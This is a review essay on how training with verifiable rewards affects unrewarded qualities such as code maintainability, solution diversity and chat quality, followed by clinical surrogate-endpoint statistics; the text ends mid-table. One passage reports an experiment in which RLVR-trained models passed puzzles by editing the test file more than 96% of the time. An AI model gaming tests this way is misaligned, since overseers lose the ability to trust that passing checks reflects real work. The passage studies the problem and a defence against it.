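### Code that passes tests but that maintainers reject

Open-source maintainers decide which changes to accept, so their decisions are a ready-made measure of the qualities that tests miss. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the original authors' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts in detail and judged none ready to merge.

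Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not work properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix them, about a third of the time the original author had spent on the whole task. Attempts that failed the tests had weak documentation and formatting about as often, so in this tiny sample passing the tests had little to do with either.

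METR (2026) followed up by asking four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. On that scale, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed.

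This gap in level does not show that quality fell. Acceptance improved over the five models in the study, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025. It may have improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test results, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The maintainers' reasons for rejection also changed. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. The next gain, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, was mostly in code quality.

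METR's 2025 post names RLVR as a reason to expect such a gap, but neither study can establish the cause. The models differ in much more than their rewards, and none can be compared with an otherwise identical model trained without tests. The agents also had only one attempt and didn't get the reviewer feedback that human contributors normally get. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining faults.

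Some of what maintainers want can be turned into checks. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, which sells a coding agent, worked with more than 20 maintainers to write grading criteria for 150 tasks. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code and requires them to fail, which shows that they detect the fault. Another limits which files the agent may change. A judge model grades readability and style.

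At launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. The scores don't distinguish ugly code from broken code, because a solution that fails any essential criterion, including correctness, gets zero. They also come from an early version of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition's public leaderboard now uses version 2.0.

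### Whether the code is harder to build on

Maintainers reject untidy code mainly because they expect trouble later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models write programs and then extend them repeatedly as the requirements grew. It measured verbosity (the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns) and erosion (the share of a program's complexity in functions with more than ten independent paths). Erosion rose in 77% of the projects and verbosity in 75.5%. The models' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as the code in 473 human-written repositories.

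That decline happens as a program grows, with the model itself unchanged. For evidence closer to the effect of training, one can compare successive releases from the same company:

| Model | Stages with all tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
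| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

OpenAI's models wrote tidier code while passing more tests, so it is possible to improve on both. Anthropic's models wrote slightly less tidy code without passing more tests. Neither pattern suggests that gains on tests made the code less tidy.

Tidiness is a proxy for how easy code is to change, which Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured more directly in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They deleted the bodies of some functions from real projects and had an agent rewrite them. An agent then tried to fix a further issue, starting from either the rewritten code or the human original. Both versions passed the existing tests. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents fixed fewer issues when they started from agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures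 of complexity mostly failed to predict which code would make later issues harder to fix. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted this better.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, reached a different conclusion. Their agents made three successive changes to a project, attempting each later change once from the developers' code and once from their own. Across 1,996 such pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code. But two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed tests for earlier changes. When the inherited code passed all those tests and didn't already solve the next task, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, a difference that could be due to chance.

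The two studies may disagree less than they appear to. Pan and colleagues used hidden tests that targeted each change, while the existing tests in the other experiment may have missed differences in input checks and error handling. If so, most of the harm in both studies came from faulty behaviour that more thorough tests would have caught, and stronger verifiable rewards would reduce it. But both studies measure trouble for the next agent, and a person reading the code might struggle with different things. Neither study compares a model before and after RLVR.

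### Variety among correct answers

The strongest evidence that verifiable rewards themselves reduce an unrewarded quality concerns variety. If a problem has two correct methods, a model that uses each half the time earns the same reward of 1 as a model that always uses the first. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the general result that once a model gives only correct answers, the RLVR objective is the same however the model divides its probability among them.

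A reward that treats two correct methods equally would not by itself change how often a model uses each, but *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) shows how chance does. Suppose a model is equally likely to use either method and writes eight responses, of which three solve the problem by the first method, one solves it by the second, and four are wrong. Under GRPO each correct response gets an advantage of 1, so the first method gets three times as much reinforcement. The model is then more likely to use that method in the next group, and the reward does nothing to correct the imbalance. With few responses per prompt, these chance imbalances accumulate until some methods almost disappear.

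*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) counted distinct correct solutions with a program that ignores differences in wording. RLVR substantially reduced their variety from its starting level at three model sizes, under both GRPO and a variant of it. The mechanism above makes the reward a convincing cause. The paper also found that leading models effectively concentrated on fewer than 1.5 solutions where as many as 355 were possible. Without an earlier measurement for comparison, this figure can't show how much variety training removed.

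How much variety disappears also depends on when training stops. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on new problems mostly levels off after the first few passes through the data, while success on the training problems keeps rising. Most later updates therefore narrow the model's answers without helping it solve more new problems.

Less varied answers hurt anyone who samples many and keeps the best, since near-copies fail together, but they don't hurt a student who wants one correct answer. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can lose a method. It may never begin the method, or it may begin and go wrong partway. A hint in the prompt might bring the method back if the model has only stopped starting it, but a model that can no longer carry it out would need more training.

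Models can apparently become more accurate without losing variety, at least in problem solving. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* proposes replaying different solutions during training, and its methods beat eight other versions of RLVR on both correctness and the variety of correct answers. This may not hold for stories and advice, because a program cannot easily tell a new idea from a reworded one in those areas.

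## What happens when both rewards are trained together

The losses described so far were in qualities that earned no reward. A developer can reward those qualities too, for example by adding chat prompts and a reward model to a maths training run. It is unclear whether the maths training would still hold back the chat training.

### A controlled comparison

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a controlled test in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without chat training, with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts per run, varying only the prompts and the rewards. The maths prompts were competition problems with known answers, so either a verifier or a reward model could score the responses. The chat prompts were open-ended requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, and only the reward model scored the responses to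 those.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths with verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths with reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half maths with verifier, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half maths, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat with reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

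The MATH500 score is the percentage of 500 maths problems that the model solves. The other two scores measure how often a judge model prefers the model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 also adjusts for answer length.

Training with both rewards together improved all three scores by a wide margin. It reached 46.5 on AlpacaEval, compared with 61.2 for training on chat alone, but the chat-only run had twice as much chat training, so the gap is not evidence of crowding out.

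Yin and colleagues provide a fairer control in a separate experiment on the number of prompts. They trained a chat-only model on about 3,000 prompts for 30 updates of 1,024 responses each, or 30,720 responses in all. The joint run had 60 updates of the same size, and half of its responses were to chat prompts, so it trained on the same number of chat responses. The chat-only model scored 46.4 on AlpacaEval and the joint one 46.5. By this measure, adding maths with a verifier neither helped nor harmed chat. A second joint run, which replaced the maths with questions from many subjects, scored slightly lower, at 43.6.

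In the maths-and-chat mixture, using the verifier instead of the reward model on the maths half lowered AlpacaEval from 54.0 to 46.5. The run with no maths at all scored about the same as the verifier run. This probably means that maths training with the reward model improved chat, perhaps because the reward model also rewards clear explanations, and that maths training with the verifier had little effect on chat.

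Even that drop is uncertain, because ArenaHard scores for the two mixtures were almost identical and AlpacaEval scores moved a lot late in training. The full chat-only run, for example, scored 45.1 on AlpacaEval after 10 passes through its prompts and 61.2 after 15. The verifier's advantage in maths is also uncertain. When the researchers repeated the run that used one reward model for everything, it scored 80.6 on MATH500, only 0.4 points below the run with the verifier.

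More surprisingly, the verifier mattered little for maths. Chat training alone raised MATH500 from 71.6 to 79.2, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about maths or statistics. According to an analysis of the errors, the gain came from better reasoning rather than better formatting. The verifier helped somewhat more on the hardest problems. On AIME, accuracy was 14.3% after maths training with the verifier and 11.7% after chat training. DeepSeek, by contrast, found that its helpfulness reward damaged programming performance. The results may differ because of training length or reward model quality, and 60 updates may have been too few for the model to learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

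The results of this experiment may not generalize far, mainly because the starting model scored 4.3 on AlpacaEval and had almost no chat ability to lose. About a quarter of its ArenaHard answers ran until they hit the length limit, compared with 3% after maths training, so much of the apparent improvement in conversation may come from learning to finish an answer. Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation. Training on maths with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while training on chat with the reward model raised it to 35.1. They did not try joint training on that model, or on the larger Qwen model they used to repeat some of the other runs. They therefore did not test the case that matters most to developers, which is adding maths to the training of a model that already writes well.

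The researchers also had to choose how to weight the two rewards. The verifier gave 0 or 1, while the reward model's scores covered a much wider range, so they divided those scores by 20. They report no other setting. Their algorithm, PPO, compares each response's reward with a second network's estimate of the expected reward, not with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. The effects of standardizing within a group, which GDPO and RDPO address, therefore did not arise.

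The chat scores come from a language model judge. When a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rescored three of the models, chat training still beat maths training on AlpacaEval, but by 13 points instead of 31. The second judge did not score the joint runs.

### One reward after the other

Developers often train on the two rewards one after the other. This makes a drop in performance easier to detect, because they can run the same test on the model before and after the second stage. Yin and colleagues tried both orders, with 5,000 prompts in each stage.

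| First stage, then second stage | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, then chat | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then maths | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Many subjects, then chat | 80.0 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat, then many subjects | 79.6 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

After chat training alone, the model scored 61.2 on AlpacaEval. A further stage of maths training with a verifier lowered its score to 52.2, the study's clearest loss of a subjective quality. When that stage instead used questions from many subjects, mostly scientific, the score fell by only 0.8 points. Those questions also had checkable answers, so the narrow range of the maths prompts probably caused more of the drop than the use of a verifier. The model's ArenaHard score did not fall after the maths stage.

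Training on maths and then chat gave an AlpacaEval score of 48.8, lower than the reverse order, even though the chat stage was as long as the chat-only run, which scored 61.2. Simple forgetting can't explain this, because no training followed the chat stage. The maths stage may have made it harder for the model to learn whatever AlpacaEval measures, or the result may be another sign of how much that score varies. On MATH500, training on maths and then chat gave the best score of any run on the 4-billion-parameter model, but sequential training used twice as many prompts as the single runs, so it should have had some advantage.

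### When one response has to earn both

In the joint runs above, each prompt had a single reward, so no response had to balance the two. The conflict is more direct when one response must satisfy both rewards, as when a bug fix has to work and also leave the rest of the program recognizable to its author.

For such cases, *Right in the Right Way* multiplies the verifier's score, 0 or 1, by the probability that a person wrote the response, as estimated by its second model, the discriminator. A response that fails the tests therefore gets a reward of 0. In the bug-fixing experiment, this method raised the share of working fixes from 50% to 65% while keeping the edits small. The RLVR model tended to rewrite programs from scratch, although the prompt included an instruction not to. A model that only imitated human fixes made small edits but often failed to fix the bug.

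The paper describes multiplying the two rewards as putting correctness first, which is true of any single response but not of the model's behaviour as a whole. The average reward is the share of responses that pass, times the average human-likeness of those that pass. Suppose rewriting the whole program passes 80% of the time and looks human with probability 0.1, while small edits pass 65% of the time and look human with probability 0.5. The average rewards are 0.08 and 0.325, so training would favour the small edits despite their lower accuracy. The experiment showed no such loss of accuracy, but the formula allows one.

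Edit size is also an easy example, because a program can count changed tokens and a developer could have rewarded small edits directly. Stories are a harder test. The method raised a small model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the win rate alone did marginally better but made the stories more alike. More than half of that model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones, and about 30% were overwritten. The discriminator kept the range of styles closer to the human one. But the "verifier" for stories was a judge model, so the experiment shows one subjective reward correcting the faults of another.

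A third experiment used a verifier with a known flaw. The model was supposed to solve arithmetic puzzles in code, but it could pass by editing the test file instead. With the discriminator, the share of puzzles it actually solved rose from 20% to 60%, and it cheated about 1% of the time. RLVR models cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is weak here because it compares the models one token at a time, and a solution that cheats can consist mostly of ordinary tokens. The discriminator evaluates the whole answer, and once cheating became common, it could use cheating as a sign that an answer came from the model. This worked even though another AI model had written the example solutions and 10% of them cheated. The way the two rewards were combined also mattered, because adding them instead of multiplying them meant that a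 detected cheat still earned the verifier's point.

*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents MAHALO, a method in which objectives share most of a model but each has its own head, the final layer that turns the model's internal state into word probabilities. The model can generate text using one head or an average of several. For maths, one head learned to prefer accurate solutions and the other engaging ones. The training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse responses. The results are therefore evidence about whether one set of parameters can hold both skills, not about what a model discovers by trial and error in reinforcement learning.

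With the heads averaged, maths accuracy rose from 0.711 to 0.725 and engagement from 0.501 to 0.873. An ordinary model with a single head reached the same accuracy, but only 0.716 for engagement. Separate heads therefore improved the subjective quality without lowering accuracy. However, accuracy had little room to change in this experiment, since imitating the preferred solutions gave 0.730. The engagement advantage was smaller in tutoring conversations, where the averaged heads scored 0.689 for accuracy and 0.451 for engagement, against 0.704 and 0.446 for the single head. A language model judged engagement in maths for both the training data and the final evaluation.

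The same paper contains a small, clear example of drift toward the measurable objective without any training of the main model. At each step of a maths solution, the main model wrote several possible continuations and a scoring model selected one. Selecting continuations likely to lead to a correct answer raised accuracy from 0.685 to 0.799 but lowered engagement from 0.513 to 0.455. Selecting for engagement raised engagement to 0.719 and also raised accuracy slightly, to 0.701. In tutoring, selecting for accuracy also lowered engagement, from 0.338 to 0.266, while selecting for engagement did not lower accuracy.

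This is claim (a), in which the checked part of a response improves and the rest gets worse. The selection itself must have caused this, since the model's parameters stayed the same. Training the model on both objectives beforehand removed most of the problem. When Shen and colleagues applied the accuracy scorer to the model with two heads, accuracy reached 0.800 and engagement fell only from 0.873 to 0.855, probably because most continuations were already engaging, so picking the most accurate one reduced engagement only slightly.

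### Staged training in published recipes

Companies' reports on their own models provide weaker comparisons but describe more realistic training. The most detailed come from NVIDIA, which has published several training recipes for its Nemotron models. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models in stages, starting with RLHF, followed by verifiable rewards for following instructions, then maths, then competitive programming. The last stage, software repair, rewarded similarity to a human fix, as judged partly by another model. They tested the models after every stage. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning.

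| After stage | Chat (ArenaHard) | Instructions (IFEval) | Maths (AIME 2025) | Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 |
| RLHF | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| Maths | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| Programming | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 |
| Software repair | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 |

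RLHF raised the chat score by 20.1 points, and the four later stages together lowered it by 2.2. The model therefore kept almost 90% of the gain through thousands of updates that mostly rewarded something else. Two other models that always reason at length lost somewhat more of their gains. The smaller lost 4.1 of 18.2 points, and the larger lost 3.6 of 16.2.

By far the largest loss in the table was on a verifiable skill. RLHF cut the score on IFEval, which checks mechanical constraints such as word limits, by 20.7 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap between the RLHF prompts and the kind of prompt in IFEval, and to a reward model that favoured qualities at odds with strict constraints. For example, people may like a response that runs over the word limit. The next stage raised the score well above its original level because a verifier for the skill was available.

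Nearly all of the net loss in chat quality also came in the instruction-following stage. The maths stage lowered the score by one more point, and the programming and repair stages recovered most of that point. The researchers attribute these later changes mainly to variation between tests and checkpoints. This pattern fits their view that one stage undoes another when the prompts are similar and the rewards conflict. A request for a summary in under 300 words is close to an ordinary chat request, but the verifier gives full marks to a bad summary of the right length. A competition maths problem doesn't resemble either request. Verifiable rewards may therefore have the greatest potential to harm writing when they check some feature of the writing itself.

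In early experiments, a verifier that only checked the constraints did lower the chat scores. The researchers found two remedies. For the model in the table, they ran this stage only in the mode without long reasoning, where they expected fewer poor responses that would still pass the check. For the models that always reason, they combined the rewards. A response that broke a constraint earned 0, and one that obeyed every constraint earned

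1 + sigmoid(z)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which its reward model score lies above or below the group's average. The sigmoid function squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1, so an average response that obeys the constraints earns 1.5 and an excellent one nearly 2. This is a conditional reward of the kind that worked best in the GDPO experiments. The models that used it still lost a few points of chat quality in this stage, so it limited the conflict without ending it.

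RLHF also improved skills it did not target. It raised the programming score by 10.5 points even though the researchers had removed maths and competitive programming from its prompts. They attribute the gain to less rambling and repetition, which lets a model finish its reasoning within the length limit. When they left maths prompts in, the AIME score fell by 2%, presumably because the reward model scores maths answers unreliably.

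Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning resists forgetting because the model learns from its own responses, so useful old behaviour keeps appearing and earning reward. This explains why a model would keep habits that help with the current task, but not why chat ability survives a stage of pure maths, during which the model writes no chat responses. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can't explain it either, because they used none. A simpler possibility is that maths updates barely change how the model responds to very different prompts. The study had no joint run for comparison, so it doesn't show whether joint training would have kept more or less of each skill.

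*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the follow-up model, reverses the order by putting instruction following first and RLHF later, though the earlier team had found that this reversal gave much worse results. Yang and colleagues explain that strict instruction training can harm chat quality, which later RLHF can repair, while their new RLHF method barely affects instruction following. That method uses a reward model that reasons about pairs of responses before scoring them. Even so, they had to restrict RLHF to responses with long reasoning, because including responses from the other mode slightly improved other results but lowered instruction following by more than they could recover. The best order evidently depends on the model and rewards, so a developer can't just copy another team's.

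They also report that trade-offs grew as they added more kinds of training. Some verifiable rewards shortened the model's reasoning and so hurt its maths, which means that one checkable skill can crowd out another. RLHF worked partly against instruction following. Their remedy was to keep copies of the model from different points in training and use the best copy for each skill as a teacher. The current model writes a response, and the teacher for that kind of prompt supplies an advantage for every token:

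advantage = log(teacher's probability) − log(current model's probability)

If the teacher gives a word a probability of 0.4 and the current model gives it 0.1, the advantage is log 4, or about 1.39, and the update makes the word more likely. If the probabilities are swapped, the advantage is about −1.39, and if they are equal, it is zero.

The best available maths teacher was the model as it stood before any reinforcement learning, which suggests that the early stages of reinforcement learning had reduced the model's maths ability, even though they mostly used verifiable rewards. For chat, 52 steps of training with a chat teacher raised the creative-writing score on a newer version of ArenaHard from 40.6 to 71.0, while ordinary RLHF took 160 steps to reach 71.2. The comparison leaves out the training needed to produce the chat teacher, which had itself been through RLHF. But it shows that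 a developer can train a subjective skill separately and then add it back without balancing its reward against a verifier's.

### Training on everything at once

Another set of NVIDIA reports supports joint training. In a paper introducing the Nemotron 3 family, NVIDIA (2025) says that training on all tasks simultaneously was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than its earlier staged training, which often made some abilities worse. The tasks included chat as well as maths, programming and using software tools. The paper shows scores rising across many benchmarks during the joint run, but gives no figures for a staged run of the same model.

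NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model trained jointly on 21 environments covering maths, code, science, safety, chat and other areas. Each environment is a set of tasks with its own scoring method. The report says that joint training gave stable gains, while training on a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks. This supports the idea that narrow training causes the harm to other skills, as does the difference between the maths and many-subject second stages in Yin and colleagues' work. The result is also consistent with each environment protecting its own skill, since a change that improved maths but worsened chat would lower the reward on the chat prompts in the same batch.

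However, this first stage used mainly verifiable rewards. A software engineering stage followed, and RLHF came last, in its own stage. The finding therefore shows that many rewards can coexist in one run, but not that a large subjective reward can coexist with a large verifiable one. The reports also give no scores for the single-environment runs, so readers can't tell how severe the regressions were or whether they affected chat.

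These results do not necessarily contradict the success of Nemotron-Cascade. Training on one environment and stopping there is different from a planned sequence in which each stage is short, the prompts barely overlap and later stages repair earlier damage. The two approaches also started from different models. Determining which is better would require comparing a staged run with a joint run that starts from the same model and uses the same prompts and computing budget, and none of these reports includes that comparison.

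NVIDIA combined the approaches in the largest model of the family. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a joint run over reasoning, coding, safety and chat environments. In parallel, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist teachers, each with a recipe suited to its area, and then used the same token-by-token method to bring their skills together in one model. Training separate specialists is expensive, so NVIDIA's decision to do it suggests that the joint run alone left some skills short of what focused training could achieve. But the reason could be convenience as much as conflict between the rewards, since teams can work on their specialists without waiting for one another, and no one has to find a single set of weights for all the rewards.

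### Mixing data or merging models

Another way to combine skills after training, which takes less compute than distilling from specialists, is to train a separate model for each objective and average their parameters. Shen and colleagues compared this kind of merging with mixing, in which a single model trains on all the preference data at once. They made the comparison on maths and on a hard case that used only pairs whose helpfulness and honesty labels disagreed.

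| Method | Maths accuracy | Maths engagement | Helpfulness, conflicting labels | Honesty, conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.711 | 0.501 | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| Mixing: one model, all data | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| Merging: separate models, averaged | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.607 | 0.350 |
| Shared model, separate heads | 0.725 | 0.873 | 0.612 | 0.353 |

For accuracy and engagement, mixing and merging gave almost the same result. With conflicting labels, mixing was far worse and left both qualities well below their starting level, while merging improved both. In that case the mixed model received opposite instructions about the same pair of responses, with nothing to tell it which objective applied. Averaging let each model learn from consistent labels first. (The starting models differed between the two experiments, so the maths scores are not comparable with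 the others.)

The disastrous case combined helpfulness and honesty, which are both matters of judgement, so neither reward was verifiable. The combination that included a verifiable objective caused no problems. Conflict between two objectives on the same responses therefore seems to matter more than whether a program can check one of them. These results come from small models trained on fixed pairs. Averaging may work less well after long reinforcement learning, when the specialist models have moved further from their common starting point.

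### Where a company puts its effort

None of this evidence shows that a verifiable reward reliably crowds out a subjective one when both get serious training. But a finished model can be much better at checkable tasks simply because its developer worked harder on them. At a public question-and-answer session in January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had got the writing in GPT-5.2 wrong. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited capacity it sometimes neglects one thing to focus on another.

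The remark describes how OpenAI divided its attention, though it is sometimes read as proof that training on code damages prose. It doesn't mention any test of GPT-5.2's writing with and without the extra reasoning training, and without such a test, that training may not have harmed the writing at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory fits the company better than it fits the model, because the scarce resource is the time of the people who do the training. A team can show progress on a coding benchmark the same day, but it has to argue that it has improved writing. If limited staff time held back GPT-5.2's writing, a larger team working on writing might have helped, but a better formula for combining rewards would not have.

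## How clinical researchers test whether a surrogate can be trusted

Developers can rarely wait to find out whether a model's advice helped anyone, so they measure something quicker, such as a judge model's preference. Clinical researchers have the same problem, and since the late 1980s statisticians have developed formal tests of whether a quick measurement can replace a slow one.

Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), require that a treatment's effect on a surrogate reliably predict its effect on the clinical outcome. This is stricter than checking that patients who do well on the surrogate also do well later. Statisticians still quote their summary, "a correlate does not a surrogate make". For example, patients who walk further in the week after an operation may recover sooner, partly because they were fitter to begin with. A painkiller could get everyone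 walking further without speeding up anyone's recovery.

### Prentice's criterion

Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Under his definition, testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid way to test whether it affects the true outcome. To check this with data, he required that the treatment provide no further information about the outcome once the surrogate is known. With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome, this means

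P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and the treatment must affect both.

Suppose tumours shrink in 60% of patients on a new drug and 40% of patients on placebo. In both groups, 80% of patients whose tumours shrink are alive two years later, compared with 50% of the rest. Overall survival is then 68% on the drug and 62% on placebo. The criterion holds because the whole gain comes from the additional patients whose tumours shrank. If the drug also caused fatal heart attacks, patients on the drug would die more often than placebo patients with the same tumour result, and the criterion would fail.

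The test needs only one trial, if it measured both the surrogate and the outcome. But it is hard to prove that the treatment has no remaining effect on the outcome after adjusting for the surrogate, so researchers often check only that the effect is no longer statistically significant. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, describes this version. A trial can pass this check just because it is too small to detect the remaining effect. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, a guide to statistical software, names lack of statistical power as a main difficulty with the criterion.

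Another problem is that a trial assigns patients to treatments at random, but not to surrogate results. Patients whose tumours shrink on the drug may differ from patients whose tumours shrink on placebo, so randomization no longer protects a comparison between them. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that adjusting for a surrogate is not equivalent to controlling it in an experiment, because other factors may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. According to Molenberghs and colleagues (2002), the criterion matches Prentice's own definition only for yes/no endpoints.

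Even a surrogate that satisfies the criterion exactly can hide harm to some patients. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate and a better surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome. The treatment raises the chance of a good outcome by 3 percentage points on average, but it harms 23.5% of patients through effects that bypass the surrogate. A trial that measured the outcome itself would also show a 3-point gain and miss the harm, so the problem is more the reliance on averages than the surrogate.

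### The proportion of the effect explained

Few surrogates capture a treatment's whole effect, so Freedman and colleagues proposed in 1992 to estimate how much they capture. As *Evaluating Surrogate Marker Information using Censored Data* (2016) describes, the researcher fits a regression of the outcome on the treatment, adds the surrogate, and sees how far the treatment's coefficient falls. If β is the original coefficient and β_S is the coefficient after adjusting for the surrogate, then

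proportion explained = 1 − β_S/β

The proportion is 1 for a perfect surrogate, where β_S is zero, and 0 for a useless one, where β_S equals β, but it can also fall below 0 or above 1. The table extends the tumour example to four invented drugs.

| Treatment | Tumours that shrink | Survival if tumour shrinks, if not | Overall survival | β (points) | β_S (points) | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
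| Placebo | 40% | 80%, 50% | 62% | | | |
| Drug A | 60% | 80%, 50% | 68% | 6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Drug B | 60% | 83%, 53% | 71% | 9 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Drug C | 60% | 75%, 45% | 63% | 1 | −5 | 6.00 |
| Drug D | 30% | 90%, 60% | 69% | 7 | 10 | −0.43 |

Drug C shrinks as many tumours as Drug A, which should add 6 points of survival, but a side effect takes away 5. The surrogate therefore "explains" 600% of the remaining 1-point gain. Drug D shrinks fewer tumours but helps patients in some other way, which makes the proportion explained negative.

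The estimate is also unstable. If a trial of Drug A had 1,000 patients in each group, the standard error of β_S would be about 2 points. Chance could then move β_S from 0 to 2, making the total effect 8 and the proportion 0.75, or to −2, making the total effect 4 and the proportion 1.50. The problem is worst when β is small, because β is the denominator. A researcher therefore needs a trial that has already shown a clear effect on the true outcome, but surrogates are supposed to make such trials unnecessary.

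Later versions depend less on the regression being correct. One, from Wang and Taylor in 2002, estimates what the treatment's effect would be if treated patients had the same distribution of surrogate values as the control group. It gives the same values for the four drugs, including the 6.00, so its values can still fall out of range.

*Doubly-robust evaluation of high-dimensional surrogate markers* (2020) warns against reading the proportion as the share of the benefit that passes through the surrogate, because a variable can capture a treatment's effect without being part of how the treatment works. For example, a blood test might track how much of a drug has reached the tumour, and predict survival well, although nothing in the blood affects survival. Measuring the share that does pass through the surrogate requires further assumptions that the data can't test.

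### Comparing effects across trials

A single trial yields one effect on the surrogate and one on the outcome, so a researcher can always find a factor that converts the first to the second. If a drug raises a blood marker by 10 units and survival by 2 months, the marker appears to be worth 0.2 months per unit. Any other marker that the drug changed would fit just as well with its own factor. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) makes this point formally. Only other trials can show whether the factor holds for other treatments.

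Daniels and Hughes in 1997, and Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues in 2000, therefore used each trial as one data point. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision-making*, review both methods. In the simplest version of the second, patient i in trial j has a surrogate value S and an outcome Y:

S_ij = s_j + a_j·Z_ij + e_ij

Y_ij = y_j + b_j·Z_ij + f_ij

Here Z is 1 for patients who got the new treatment and 0 for the others, a_j and b_j are the treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome in that trial, and e and f are each patient's deviations from the average. Two separate measures follow:

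individual-level R² = the squared correlation between e and f

trial-level R² = the squared correlation between a and b

Individual-level R² measures how well a surrogate predicts which patients will do well, and trial-level R² measures how well it predicts which treatments will work. Individual-level R² can be high even when trial-level R² is close to zero.

Four invented trials show how. In each, tumours shrink in 40% of patients on placebo. Those patients live 24 months on average and the other placebo patients live 12, for an overall average of 16.8 months. All four drugs shrink tumours in more patients than placebo does, but three are toxic and shorten the life of everyone who takes them, by 3 months in trial 2, 2 months in trial 3 and 4 months in trial 4.

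| Trial | Tumours that shrink on the drug | Effect on shrinkage (points) | Gain predicted from patients (months) | Actual effect on survival (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +10 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| 2 | 60% | +20 | +2.4 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 70% | +30 | +3.6 | +1.6 |
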